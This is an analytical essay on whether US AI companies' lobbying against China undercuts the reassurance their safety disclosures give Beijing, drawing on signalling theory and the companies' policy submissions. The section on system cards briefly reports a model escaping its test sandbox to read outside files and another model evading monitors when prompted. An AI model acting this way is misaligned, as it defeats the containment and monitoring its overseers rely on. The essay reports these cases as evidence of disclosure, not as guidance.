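# How US AI companies' advocacy against China affects the reassurance their safety disclosures offer

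## Reassurance between rival states and the part AI companies play in it

In international relations, reassurance means convincing a rival that one does not intend to exploit it, so that the rival can safely show restraint. It matters for artificial intelligence because the United States and China lead the world in building it, and each fears what the other might do with an advantage. Private companies do most of the building. The best-known US frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

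Frontier developers publish detailed accounts of how dangerous their models are, how they tested them and what safeguards they added. Foreign governments can read these safety disclosures and might find them reassuring. But some of the same companies press the US government to keep advanced chips out of China, accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models and argue that the United States must stay ahead. This advocacy might cancel any reassurance the disclosures offer.

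### The security dilemma

Two states can both prefer peace and still arm against each other. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, attributed much of this to the fact that many of the measures a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Bars on a window protect a house without threatening the neighbours, but the large navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid a rival's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, British ministers correctly saw it as aimed at Britain, but they often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the British fleet.

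Jervis also used Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Every hunter likes venison best, but the hunters will catch the stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A hunter who suspects that someone else will leave to chase a rabbit does better to chase one too. Voicing that suspicion makes the others expect the speaker to leave, so they become more likely to leave themselves, which gives the speaker a stronger reason to go. The complaint against American companies' China advocacy is essentially the same argument, but the analogy is imperfect because Jervis's hunters speak for themselves, whereas a company that warns against China does not decide whether the United States cooperates.

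The dilemma is sharper when a state has more to lose by trusting wrongly. A state that could survive a betrayal can wait and watch. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the opposite case, in which foreign governments fear that powerful AI would let the United States threaten their survival, and so consider attacking first. They think it far from clear that such dominance is technically possible, but the fear of it could be enough to prompt an attack. Karl Mueller similarly argues, in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real state. He lists reassurance as one of three ways to prevent such an attack, along with hardening the targets and threatening retaliation.

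### Why AI makes reassurance hard

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) showed that trustworthy states can overcome mistrust by sending each other costly signals, provided they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation. This is harder with AI because a rival can observe so little.

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, which need large physical plants, whereas private companies lead the development of AI in laboratories and computing clusters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes this contrast from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Even the American government sees only part of the companies' work. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise and the government is trying to catch up. Americans know no more about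 private work in China. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that Chinese developers may well have very strong systems they have not shown anyone.

Intentions are even harder to observe, because the same model can write commercial software or look for security holes in a foreign network. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describe civilian and military AI as often functionally identical. Inspectors could tell them apart only by intruding on military and economic secrets. But without some way of checking, each side can use the other as an excuse not to hold back. When asked whether the United States might pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers'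 *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses this exchange to illustrate the problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes the more general point that states will probably accept lasting restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same.

AI companies cannot make promises for the United States, but they hold most of the facts a rival would want. Patell and Guest give three reasons why a foreign government might care what these companies do. First, the US government may buy strategic capabilities from them. In 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, the government may draw closer to the companies in future. Third, foreign governments may believe in close ties that do not exist. Their example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Chinese military researchers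 consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. However, those researchers were writing about what a company could do, and treating what a company wants as what its government wants is a further step.

American analysts make a similar inference about Chinese companies. *Red Lines* (2026), from the same think tank as the study of government expertise, counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful systems and treats China's companies, army and party as no longer separate.

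### What a safety disclosure contains

The longest kind of safety disclosure is the system card, which a developer publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to the public, while only vetted users can use Mythos, which has looser limits.

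A foreign official could learn a good deal from Anthropic's safety disclosure. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It acknowledged some uncertainty about this. It described tests of the model's skill at breaking into software, audits of its behaviour, and checks by METR, an outside evaluation group. It explained which requests its filters block, and that it had set them to block some harmless ones too. It also reported failures, including one during outside testing in which the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

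Disclosures also show that internal limits exist. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own rulebook, a level that requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed the precautions, including stricter isolation and monitoring of the model's full activity. The company also acknowledged there that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

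Admissions like these are the best argument that disclosure can reassure a rival. A company that wanted only to look good would leave them out, and a Chinese reader can learn from them that American developers look for dangers and sometimes hold themselves back. Cold War governments similarly used confidence-building measures to reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits on weapons. The staged plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also puts voluntary disclosure early, so that governments do not mistake rapid progress for a sign of a coming attack.

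But the reader has to take a lot on trust, because Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and the public version of the risk report behind the card has redactions. The company also ties its testing to Californian and European rules, so some of the openness may reflect legal duty more than goodwill. The larger gap is that a system card covers accidents and misuse by criminals or terrorists, but not what the US government would do with the model. Beijing also learns from the passage showing OpenAI's caution that an American company has a system able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected networks without a person guiding each step. A reader could find that comforting or threatening, depending on what they already believe about the United States.

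### The companies, the chips and distillation

Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American firms do not all want the same thing from Washington. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, earns money from sales to China that other companies want the government to stop.

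Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models abroad. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of the controls, argues that chips became the target because policymakers in Washington combined two ideas: that whoever restricts computing hardware can steer AI development, and that the United States should exploit the technologies where it holds a choke point. The Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced chips anywhere in China in October 2022 and closed loopholes a year later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) describes a later round of controls that added more chipmaking equipment, as well as high-bandwidth memory, a component that advanced computing depends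 on.

Since then, US policy has both loosened and tightened. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, officials consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents case by case instead of presuming refusal. Under the rule's strict conditions, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the goods. Officials still presume refusal for more powerful chips, and for sales to companies located outside China whose headquarters or parent company is in China.

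A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent time on one in a data centre abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department moved against this on 16 November with a rule that makes data centres and exporters check who owns or controls their customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that the rule requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The same month, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that the official in charge of the controls had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. A Chinese official would have trouble inferring a single American intention from these actions.

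Distillation, the other recurring subject, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The method is ordinary, but companies object to its use on their models without permission. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" extraction from American models, including Claude and GPT. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and replied that many AI companies use distillation.

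### Who speaks for China

Outsiders hear Chinese reactions through a few channels of unequal weight. The Foreign Ministry's spokespeople answer reporters at regular press conferences, where they speak with full authority but give little detail. The Commerce Ministry responds on trade, sanctions and technology. State media can be blunter. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that September calling for both continued chip restrictions and cooperation with China, the Foreign Ministry warned against "fearmongering", while the state-run newspaper *Global Times* saw a "Cold War playbook" in the essay.

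University experts argue at greater length, often in English and for American readers. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), for example, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing faults both governments for saying one thing and doing another, and asks them to tone down rhetoric that treats every AI development as a move in a rivalry. Finally, the Chinese technology press covers American models for engineers and investors, who may care more about performance and access than about diplomacy. None of these channels is direct evidence of what the leadership thinks in private.

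### The claim and its four questions

Some writers already suspect that advocacy undoes reassurance. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, published in Palladium, argues that companies aim their warnings at officials in Washington, but that China "is an audience too" and may start to race because Americans keep insisting that the loser will lose everything. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* adds that talk of a race leads policymakers to see even precautions as offensive moves. Both reason from how a worried government would probably react, and neither documents a case in which an American company's statements changed Chinese officials' minds.

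The claim under test is that when a frontier developer publishes a safety disclosure, it gives the Chinese government some reason to believe that Americans are developing AI carefully and might keep to an agreement on restraint. On this account, when the same developer lobbies for chip controls, accuses Chinese rivals of theft and urges Washington to preserve the US lead, it sends a counter-signal that weakens that belief. The Chinese government would take both as evidence of what the United States intends, and end up no more reassured than before, or less.

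For that to be true, each of these questions needs the answer yes:

1. Do people in China who matter hear the advocacy? Amodei's essay drew a reply from the Foreign Ministry within two days. A comment filed with a federal agency may find no Chinese reader at all.

2. Do they attribute it to the American state? They might instead see a company looking after itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) offers some support for that reading, since it describes companies invoking the rivalry with China when they ask for lighter regulation at home.

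3. Does it change what they believe? Officials who already assume the worst of Washington learn little from one more hostile essay, and if the disclosures never reassured them there is nothing to cancel. The export controls also have an effect of their own. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, in the report by ABC News, what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. That question would be just as pressing if no AI company had ever lobbied for the restrictions.

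4. Does it change what China does? Governments can resent each other and still negotiate: Xiao notes that the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to open an official dialogue on AI, in a period of growing mistrust. A reassured government might also go on racing, simply because it wants the economic benefits.

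## What signalling theory predicts when one company both reassures and threatens

A suspicious observer who receives both reassurances and threats from the same sender has to decide how much weight to give each. Scholars of international relations have studied this problem for decades, mostly in governments. Their answers are fairly definite when a government speaks for itself, but less definite when a company speaks, because its words may not reveal what its government wants.

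### Cheap talk and costly signals

A signal is any statement or act from which an observer infers the sender's intentions. Jervis pointed out in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) that a sender who means harm can send most signals as easily as one who does not. Observers therefore put more trust in indices, his term for behaviour they think the sender could not easily manipulate. His examples include very expensive actions and private messages that the observer overhears.

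Cheap talk is a statement that its sender gives up nothing to make, whether it is true or false. It can still be informative. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) traces the formal study of cheap talk to a model by Crawford and Sobel, who showed that a sender and a receiver can communicate more precisely when their interests are closer. Rivals have more reason to mislead each other, so they should believe less of what they hear from each other. Patell and Guest treat private diplomatic assurances as the textbook case of cheap talk and consider them noisy evidence, though better than none.

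A costly signal is one that would be too costly for a sender with other intentions to imitate. The important cost is the one a liar would bear, and *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that an honest sender may bear none. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways to create such costs. Leaders can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money up front, as when they mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely than sinking costs does. Fearon also noted that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

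Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more mechanisms. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fall due later whatever the sender does. The sender bears reducible costs up front but can recover some of them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a sender more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

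In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these four mechanisms to AI. It classed public commitments to test models as tying hands, spending on test facilities as a sunk cost, tools that account for the chips in data centres as an instalment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. In a case study on private companies, it noted that Anthropic held back Claude until a competitor had released a similarly capable product. CSET counted the delay as a costly signal that the company would give up some advantage to avoid a rush.

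Under this scheme, a system card is more than cheap talk, because the developer has paid for the tests and described safeguards that outsiders can later accuse it of dropping. This helps outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones, but it does much less to show whether the United States would honour an agreement or exploit it, because a government seeking dominance would also want models that stay inside their sandboxes and refuse to help terrorists.

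The advocacy is cheaper. An essay or a letter to a federal agency costs a company little, although some related acts cost more, such as refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies and losing their business. Beijing may still give the essay more weight than its low cost suggests, because the company wrote it for Washington and so had no obvious reason to deceive Beijing. That makes the essay similar to the overheard message on Jervis's list. But the company might have been exaggerating for its audience in Washington.

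### Why reassurance is the harder signal to send

Few scholars dispute that states can raise an adversary's estimate of their willingness to fight. Scholars disagree much more about whether states can convince an adversary that they are harmless. Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder, for reasons that bear directly on AI.

One obstacle to reassurance is that power shifts. A rising state with hostile aims has reason to behave well until it is strong enough not to, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of its intentions. Yoder's example is American uncertainty about China in the early 2000s. China was cooperating with institutions led by the United States, but a hostile China would have done the same, because cooperation let it grow without provoking containment. Beijing can now apply this reasoning to an America that expects to pull ahead in AI. Patell and Guest think the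 problem is especially bad in this case. If powerful AI offered dominance, an aggressive government would accept almost any sunk cost to avoid an attack while it built the system. Public promises would not help much either, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Even a sincere government could lose an election or change its mind once dominance was within reach.

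Reassurance is also risky for honest senders. A state that cuts its forces to calm one rival exposes itself to others, so peaceful states tend to make small gestures, which hostile states can copy at little risk. A state that intends to fight can more easily make a credible threat, because it can stake its reputation on the threat and expect to keep that reputation by following through. AI companies face a similar problem with reassurance. The disclosures that would reassure Beijing most, such as what the US military does with a model or how the company trains it, would also harm an honest American company most.

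Finally, an observer often cannot tell which issue lies behind an act of cooperation. When Anthropic sets its filters to block some harmless biology questions, it could be worried about terrorists, lawsuits, regulators or international stability. A Chinese official could infer much about restraint between states only from the last of these motives. Yoder adds that a sender with hostile aims will encourage the flattering interpretation, and the receiver knows this.

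All this suggests that hostile advocacy should change Beijing's beliefs more than a similarly prominent safety disclosure. But the inference has a gap, because Yoder's argument concerns states that stake their own reputations on their threats. A company that urges containment has not threatened anyone, so it has no threat to carry out if the government ignores its advice.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how a rational observer would combine the two signals. The observer starts with a belief, expressed as odds, and multiplies the odds by how much likelier the new evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false:

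odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability if false)

Suppose an official in Beijing wants to know whether the United States would honour an agreement on mutual restraint, and puts the probability at 0.5. Call a United States that would honour it "restrained" and one that would not "exploiting". The numbers here are invented for illustration.

An American developer now publishes a safety disclosure. The official thinks the probability of such a disclosure is 0.8 if the United States is restrained and 0.4 if it is exploiting. Because the disclosure is twice as likely if the United States is restrained, the official's odds of restraint rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or a probability of 0.67.

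Then the same developer urges Washington to contain China. The official puts the probability of this at 0.3 if the United States is restrained and 0.9 if it is exploiting. The odds that it is restrained therefore fall by a factor of three, from 2:1 to 2:3, and the probability drops to 0.40. The official is now less reassured than before either message, so in this case the advocacy has more than cancelled the disclosure.

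But the official may suspect that the developer only wants to hold back its Chinese competitors. Suppose there is a one-half chance that the motive is commercial, and that a commercially motivated developer would advocate against China with probability 0.9 whatever the United States intends. The probability of seeing the advocacy is then 0.6 if the United States is restrained, the average of 0.9 and 0.3, and still 0.9 if it is exploiting. The odds of restraint fall only from 2:1 to 4:3. The official's belief that the United States is restrained is now 0.57, lower than after the disclosure alone but higher than at the start.

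A suspected commercial motive can weaken the counter-signal, because the listener learns little from a message that would have been sent anyway. With these numbers, the two signals cancel exactly when there is a one-in-four chance that the motive is commercial, and belief returns to 0.5. Cynicism about American companies can therefore make a Chinese official more hopeful about the American government.

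The same official could also suspect that the disclosure has little to do with American intentions, since the company has legal duties to meet and customers to impress. If there is a one-half chance that the disclosure would have appeared with probability 0.8 whatever those intentions were, it raises the official's belief only to 0.57, and the discounted advocacy then lowers it to 0.47. The result is worst when an official dismisses the disclosure as public relations but takes the advocacy at face value.

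| How the official interprets the two signals | Belief after the disclosure | Belief after the advocacy as well |
|---|---|---|
| Both at face value | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Advocacy has a one-half chance of being commercial | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Both have a one-half chance of being unrelated to US intentions | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Disclosure ignored, advocacy at face value | 0.50 | 0.25 |

These calculations treat the two signals as independent once the observer has settled on a view of American intentions. That is a strong assumption when one company sends both. An official might decide that the company publishes its safety record to earn trust in Washington and then uses that trust to lobby against China, in which case the disclosure would lose most of its value. The official might instead conclude from a frank disclosure that the company generally means what it writes. A purely commercial motive for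 the advocacy would then seem less plausible, and the advocacy would do more damage to the reassurance.

### Attribution: company, state or both

Attribution is how far a foreign government treats a company's words and acts as evidence of its home state's intentions. In the example, it determines how much each signal can change an official's belief. An official who saw no connection between American companies and the American government would stay at 0.5, neither reassured by the disclosure nor alarmed by the advocacy.

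The discount for commercial motive applies only if the official thinks the company and the state are separate. An official who believes that companies steer the state will think that a company seeking containment for profit will probably get it, so the profit motive becomes a reason to expect exploitation. Commercial advocacy is then much more likely in a world where the United States exploits its rivals than in one where it does not. If it is again three times as likely, the official's belief falls back to 0.40. An official who believes instead that the state steers companies reaches the same number, because that official treats a company's essay as official policy.

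Both beliefs have some basis in psychology. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that observers commonly see another country's behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is. They tend to see a plan in what was only a quarrel between departments or a coincidence. The Chinese military researchers who treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power may have made this mistake. CSET, by contrast, warns that private companies' interests may conflict with those of their home countries, and its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments.

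An attentive observer could also compare what companies ask for with what the government does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as though it were in a race. Each loosening is also evidence that the companies asking for tighter controls do not run American policy. The paper attributes much of the lobbying for a race to the technology industry and compares it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. A Chinese official who accepted both points would have good grounds for applying the discount. The official's decision depends only on suspecting a commercial motive, and showing that the motive really is commercial would take separate evidence.

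A government need not attribute all of a company's messages to the same actor. One that already distrusts the United States might blame the state for a company's hostility but credit only the company for its caution, as in the last row of the table. This distinction is easy to draw by mistake, but it is sometimes justified, because a company's request for export controls directly concerns government policy and a test for sandbox escapes does not.

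### One statement, several audiences

A company that warns Congress about China wants Congress to act, and a mild warning may not be enough, so it has a reason to portray the two countries' aims as far apart. Yoder finds that states bargaining over something they both want have the same incentive, and exaggerate how incompatible their goals are to win concessions. A state that wants to reassure has the opposite incentive and plays the differences down. The company therefore has a reason to stress the differences to one audience and play them down to the other, but it has to publish one text for both.

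Adding a friendly paragraph to a hawkish document may not reassure Chinese readers. They can guess that the paragraph was written for foreigners and the hawkish pages for Washington, and may treat the hawkish pages as the company's real opinion. Toning down the whole document would be more convincing to Beijing, but it would weaken the company's case to Congress.

Threats and reassurance arguably belong together. Yoder draws on the American strategist Thomas Schelling, who observed that the threat "stop or I'll shoot" works only with an implicit promise not to shoot if the other person stops, because otherwise the target gains nothing by giving in. A company could similarly argue that chip controls give China a reason to negotiate, and that its own evident concern for safety shows there would be something worth negotiating about. But the company controls neither the threat nor the promise.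 Only the US government can offer to lift the chip controls, and unless it does, Chinese officials have no reason to think that restraint would bring relief.

States can also be tough on one issue and accommodating on another. The United States, for example, can bargain hard over Taiwan while seeking common ground on trade. In principle, a company could likewise oppose chip sales to China and support joint work on safety. But this works only if observers see the issues as separate, and here they overlap heavily, because the chips China would use for safety research are the same ones American advocates want to keep from its army.

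CSET calls sending more than one signal "multivalent signaling" and notes that the signals can reinforce or contradict each other. Matching messages from government and industry can make a commitment more credible. CSET's study of American support for "democratic AI" shows that a message can also have unwanted effects on audiences it wasn't meant for. The phrase expresses a commitment to human rights and privacy, but it can alienate partners who do not share those values and lead to accusations of hypocrisy.

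Hearing from more companies may help a careful listener. According to Trager, the economist Marco Battaglini showed that when several experts advise on a question with more than one dimension, the listener can under some conditions learn everything they know, even if each of them is biased. Beijing hears from Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, as well as from companies that want the sales stopped. An analyst who knew which way each company leaned and what it stood to gain could use one to correct for the other, though this demands a lot of the analyst.

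Companies can also influence what a foreign government believes through how they spend money. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, analyses firms under strong competitive pressure that make expensive changes because they expect two countries to cooperate. If these changes are expensive enough, a leader with good intentions can reveal them just by announcing a plan to cooperate. American AI companies could in theory make this kind of change by investing in joint safety work with Chinese partners, but those that turn away Chinese customers are making the opposite change.

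### The hawk's advantage

Some research predicts nearly the opposite, that a hawkish reputation makes an offer of cooperation more credible. The usual example is Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist who visited China in 1972. If this applied to AI companies, their toughness on China would make their calls for cooperation more credible.

*The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two states that distrust each other and learn over two rounds whether they can cooperate. In one state, voters choose between a more hawkish and a more dovish party after watching the first round. When trust is low but continued conflict is very damaging, the leader most likely to begin cooperation is a moderate from the hawkish party. Doves are better at getting the other side to cooperate in the short run, but cooperation started by a hawk is more likely to last. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes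 and Weeks 2019) reports survey experiments which found that hawks are better placed domestically to initiate reconciliation.

The explanation is another application of Bayes' rule. Leaders know more about foreign affairs than voters do. Voters expect a dove to seek peace whether or not the moment is right, so a dove's proposal tells them little. They learn more from a hawk's proposal, because a hawk would not make one without a good reason. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, points out that this advantage depends on leaders having to face less informed voters. In many autocracies they do not, and the insiders who can remove a leader usually know foreign affairs well enough to judge when peace is wise without a hawk's proposal. The hawk's advantage then disappears, and doves such as Mikhail Gorbachev are free to act on their preferences.

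Part of this could carry over to companies. Frontier developers know more about AI than Congress does, and a developer that has spent years warning about China is hard to dismiss as naive when it recommends talks. Amodei's September 2026 essay, which combines chip restrictions with cooperation, could have this effect on American readers.

It is much less clear that hawkishness could have the same effect on Chinese audiences. A hawk's advantage is with the hawk's own public. Goldfien cites recent work suggesting that foreign governments and publics may prefer to deal with doves, whose interest in diplomacy seems sincere. Foreign leaders do sometimes value a hawk as a partner. Gorbachev valued Ronald Reagan, and Egypt's Anwar Sadat valued Israel's Menachem Begin, because Reagan and Begin could win support at home for a deal. A company's chief executive cannot sign a treaty or get the Senate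 to ratify one.

A company that asks for chip controls and safety talks in the same essay has not clearly acted out of character. Nixon's visit to China was informative because it conflicted with his reputation as an anti-communist. The equivalent for a frontier developer would be to support an agreement that relaxed the controls it had campaigned for, or that limited its own training runs along with those of its Chinese rivals. A company gives up very little by calling for talks. A hawkish reputation might still help indirectly if it helped the company persuade Washington to make an offer, but Beijing would then be responding to that offer rather than to the company.

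### Ideal observers and real ones

The models describe an observer who knows what each signal costs, has fixed beliefs about how often each kind of sender would use it, and updates correctly. In most of them, the sender is a single actor whose intentions stay fixed. None of this fits the present case well, because the sender is a company, the intentions belong to a government that changes hands, and the observer is a bureaucracy with many readers. The theory can show that advocacy would outweigh disclosure under some assumptions and not under others, but it cannot supply the probabilities. There is little empirical work even on states. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model of reassurance in the laboratory partly because researchers had little evidence on when well-meaning rivals manage to build trust.

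Historical research suggests that leaders often depart from the ideal. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) compared explanations of how governments judge an adversary's intentions, using 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. The cases were the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union and Britain's assessments of Nazi Germany. The evidence favoured what Yarhi-Milo calls selective attention. Policymakers sometimes ignored costly signals and gave more weight to less costly but more vivid information, such as personal and emotionally involving encounters. According to *Summary and Implications*, the closing chapter of Yarhi-Milo's book on the subject, they also favoured signs that fitted their existing theories and attitude to the adversary. Intelligence agencies concentrated on whatever matched their own expertise.

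If Chinese institutions behave in the same way, the two kinds of message may reach different readers. A chief executive's essay that names China as a danger is short, vivid and easy to quote to a minister. A system card is longer, drier and harder to quote, but technical specialists in a ministry or state laboratory might study it closely. The leadership could then become more alarmed while its specialists became somewhat less alarmed, and the outcome would depend on whose advice the leadership follows. This is an extrapolation, since all three of Yarhi-Milo's cases concern American or British officials assessing other countries.

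## What the companies have told the US government about China

How far advocacy can undo reassurance depends partly on how hostile the advocacy is. Much of it is public, and several companies' positions are easy to compare because they answered the same request in early 2025, when the White House science office invited comments on an AI Action Plan that would set the new administration's priorities. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025), the official record, lists 10,068 replies. Officials had asked how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and how to keep burdensome rules from hampering companies, so a company that wrote about dominance was partly repeating the question.

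### The Action Plan submissions

Of the three best-known frontier developers, OpenAI wrote the most hostile reply. Lehane (2025), its vice-president of global affairs, wanted the plan to ensure that American AI built on democratic principles would continue to prevail over the "autocratic, authoritarian AI" of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Lehane proposed sorting countries into three tiers. China and a few countries aligned with it would form the lowest tier and have no access to what OpenAI called democratic AI systems. The US government would also coordinate worldwide bans on Chinese AI infrastructure such as Huawei's chips.

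OpenAI also used China to argue for domestic policies it wanted. Lehane wrote that state AI laws helped Chinese companies because states could enforce them more easily against American companies. He wrote that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted work and Americans could not. He also argued that money for data centres would go to CCP-backed projects unless the United States moved fast, and that federal agencies should adopt AI sooner because Chinese agencies had ambitious targets.

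Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of this kind of lobbying, counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, with at least one in every policy proposal. The count is right if it includes abbreviations. Lehane wrote "PRC" 19 times, "CCP" 12 times, and "China" or "Chinese" only five times. Every proposal does mention China, though the one on government adoption does so only in the summary.

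Anthropic (2025) used "China" or "Chinese" only six times in ten pages, but ended with the hope that America would remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries". Its requests were more technical than OpenAI's and in some ways tougher. It asked the government to control exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had introduced for sale to China, and to require anti-smuggling agreements from high-risk countries that wanted to host more than 50,000 American chips. It also wanted to lower the limit of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, that buyers in many countries could order without review. Finally, it asked that US intelligence agencies make adversaries' AI development a top priority and monitor it together with frontier companies. A Chinese official might find this more alarming than OpenAI's rhetoric, because the companies would be helping US intelligence agencies monitor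 China.

Anthropic used its own safety disclosures to make this case. It cited the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as evidence that models were getting better at helping with biological weapons, and argued that the government therefore needed to test models itself, particularly as China was building powerful ones. It added that DeepSeek's R1 model was not a direct national-security danger, but had answered most questions about biological weapons even when the person asking was clearly malicious. This claim is narrower and easier to test than any in OpenAI's passage on DeepSeek.

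Google's 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions China only in a passage on patents. Google noted that the number of US patents granted to China had risen by more than 30% in a year, and asked the government to preserve a procedure for challenging patents granted in error. Its other requests were much like OpenAI's, including more energy, room to train on copyrighted material and a federal law overriding state laws. It justified them by citing a "global AI competition" but named no opponent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Google and OpenAI side by side as examples of the same race rhetoric. Their rhetoric is similar, but Google's response shows that a company could ask for nearly the same things without portraying China as an enemy.

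Meta, which gives away the weights of its Llama models, argued that restricting exports of open models would let companies like DeepSeek set the global standard. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, both Meta and OpenAI used DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek became well known. Platformer also noted that the companies rarely mentioned safety. The word appears three times in OpenAI's submission and once in Google's, and Anthropic mostly presented AI risks as national security issues. What the companies told the White House gives little indication of how much they publish about the dangers of their models.

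### Anthropic's case on chips

Anthropic had taken its position on chips before the Action Plan. In January 2025, shortly after R1 came out, Amodei published a post about DeepSeek and export controls. He argued that the cost of a given level of AI had been falling for years, so a cheaper Chinese model was roughly as expected, and that DeepSeek's skill made the controls more important. He wrote that with millions of advanced chips, China might catch up with the United States and then pull ahead militarily. He also pointed out that DeepSeek's researchers answered to an authoritarian government, though he did not call them adversaries.

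The fullest version of the argument came in December 2025, when Anthropic's head of national security testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) conceded that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. China also produced far more science and engineering graduates, and its manufacturing and defence industries were more than twice as large. But Chhabra argued that the United States led in chips. The best American designs were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and American companies' chips were being made in perhaps a hundred times the quantity. China also could not legally buy the Dutch lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

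Chhabra concluded that access to chips and the tools for making them was the most important factor Washington could control. He wanted allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, including servicing and components for machines China already had. Finished chips can be smuggled or stockpiled, but a country with a full set of machines can keep producing them. He also urged the government to refuse exports of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. A few weeks later the Commerce Department began considering H200 sales case by case, contrary to one of Anthropic's most specific requests.

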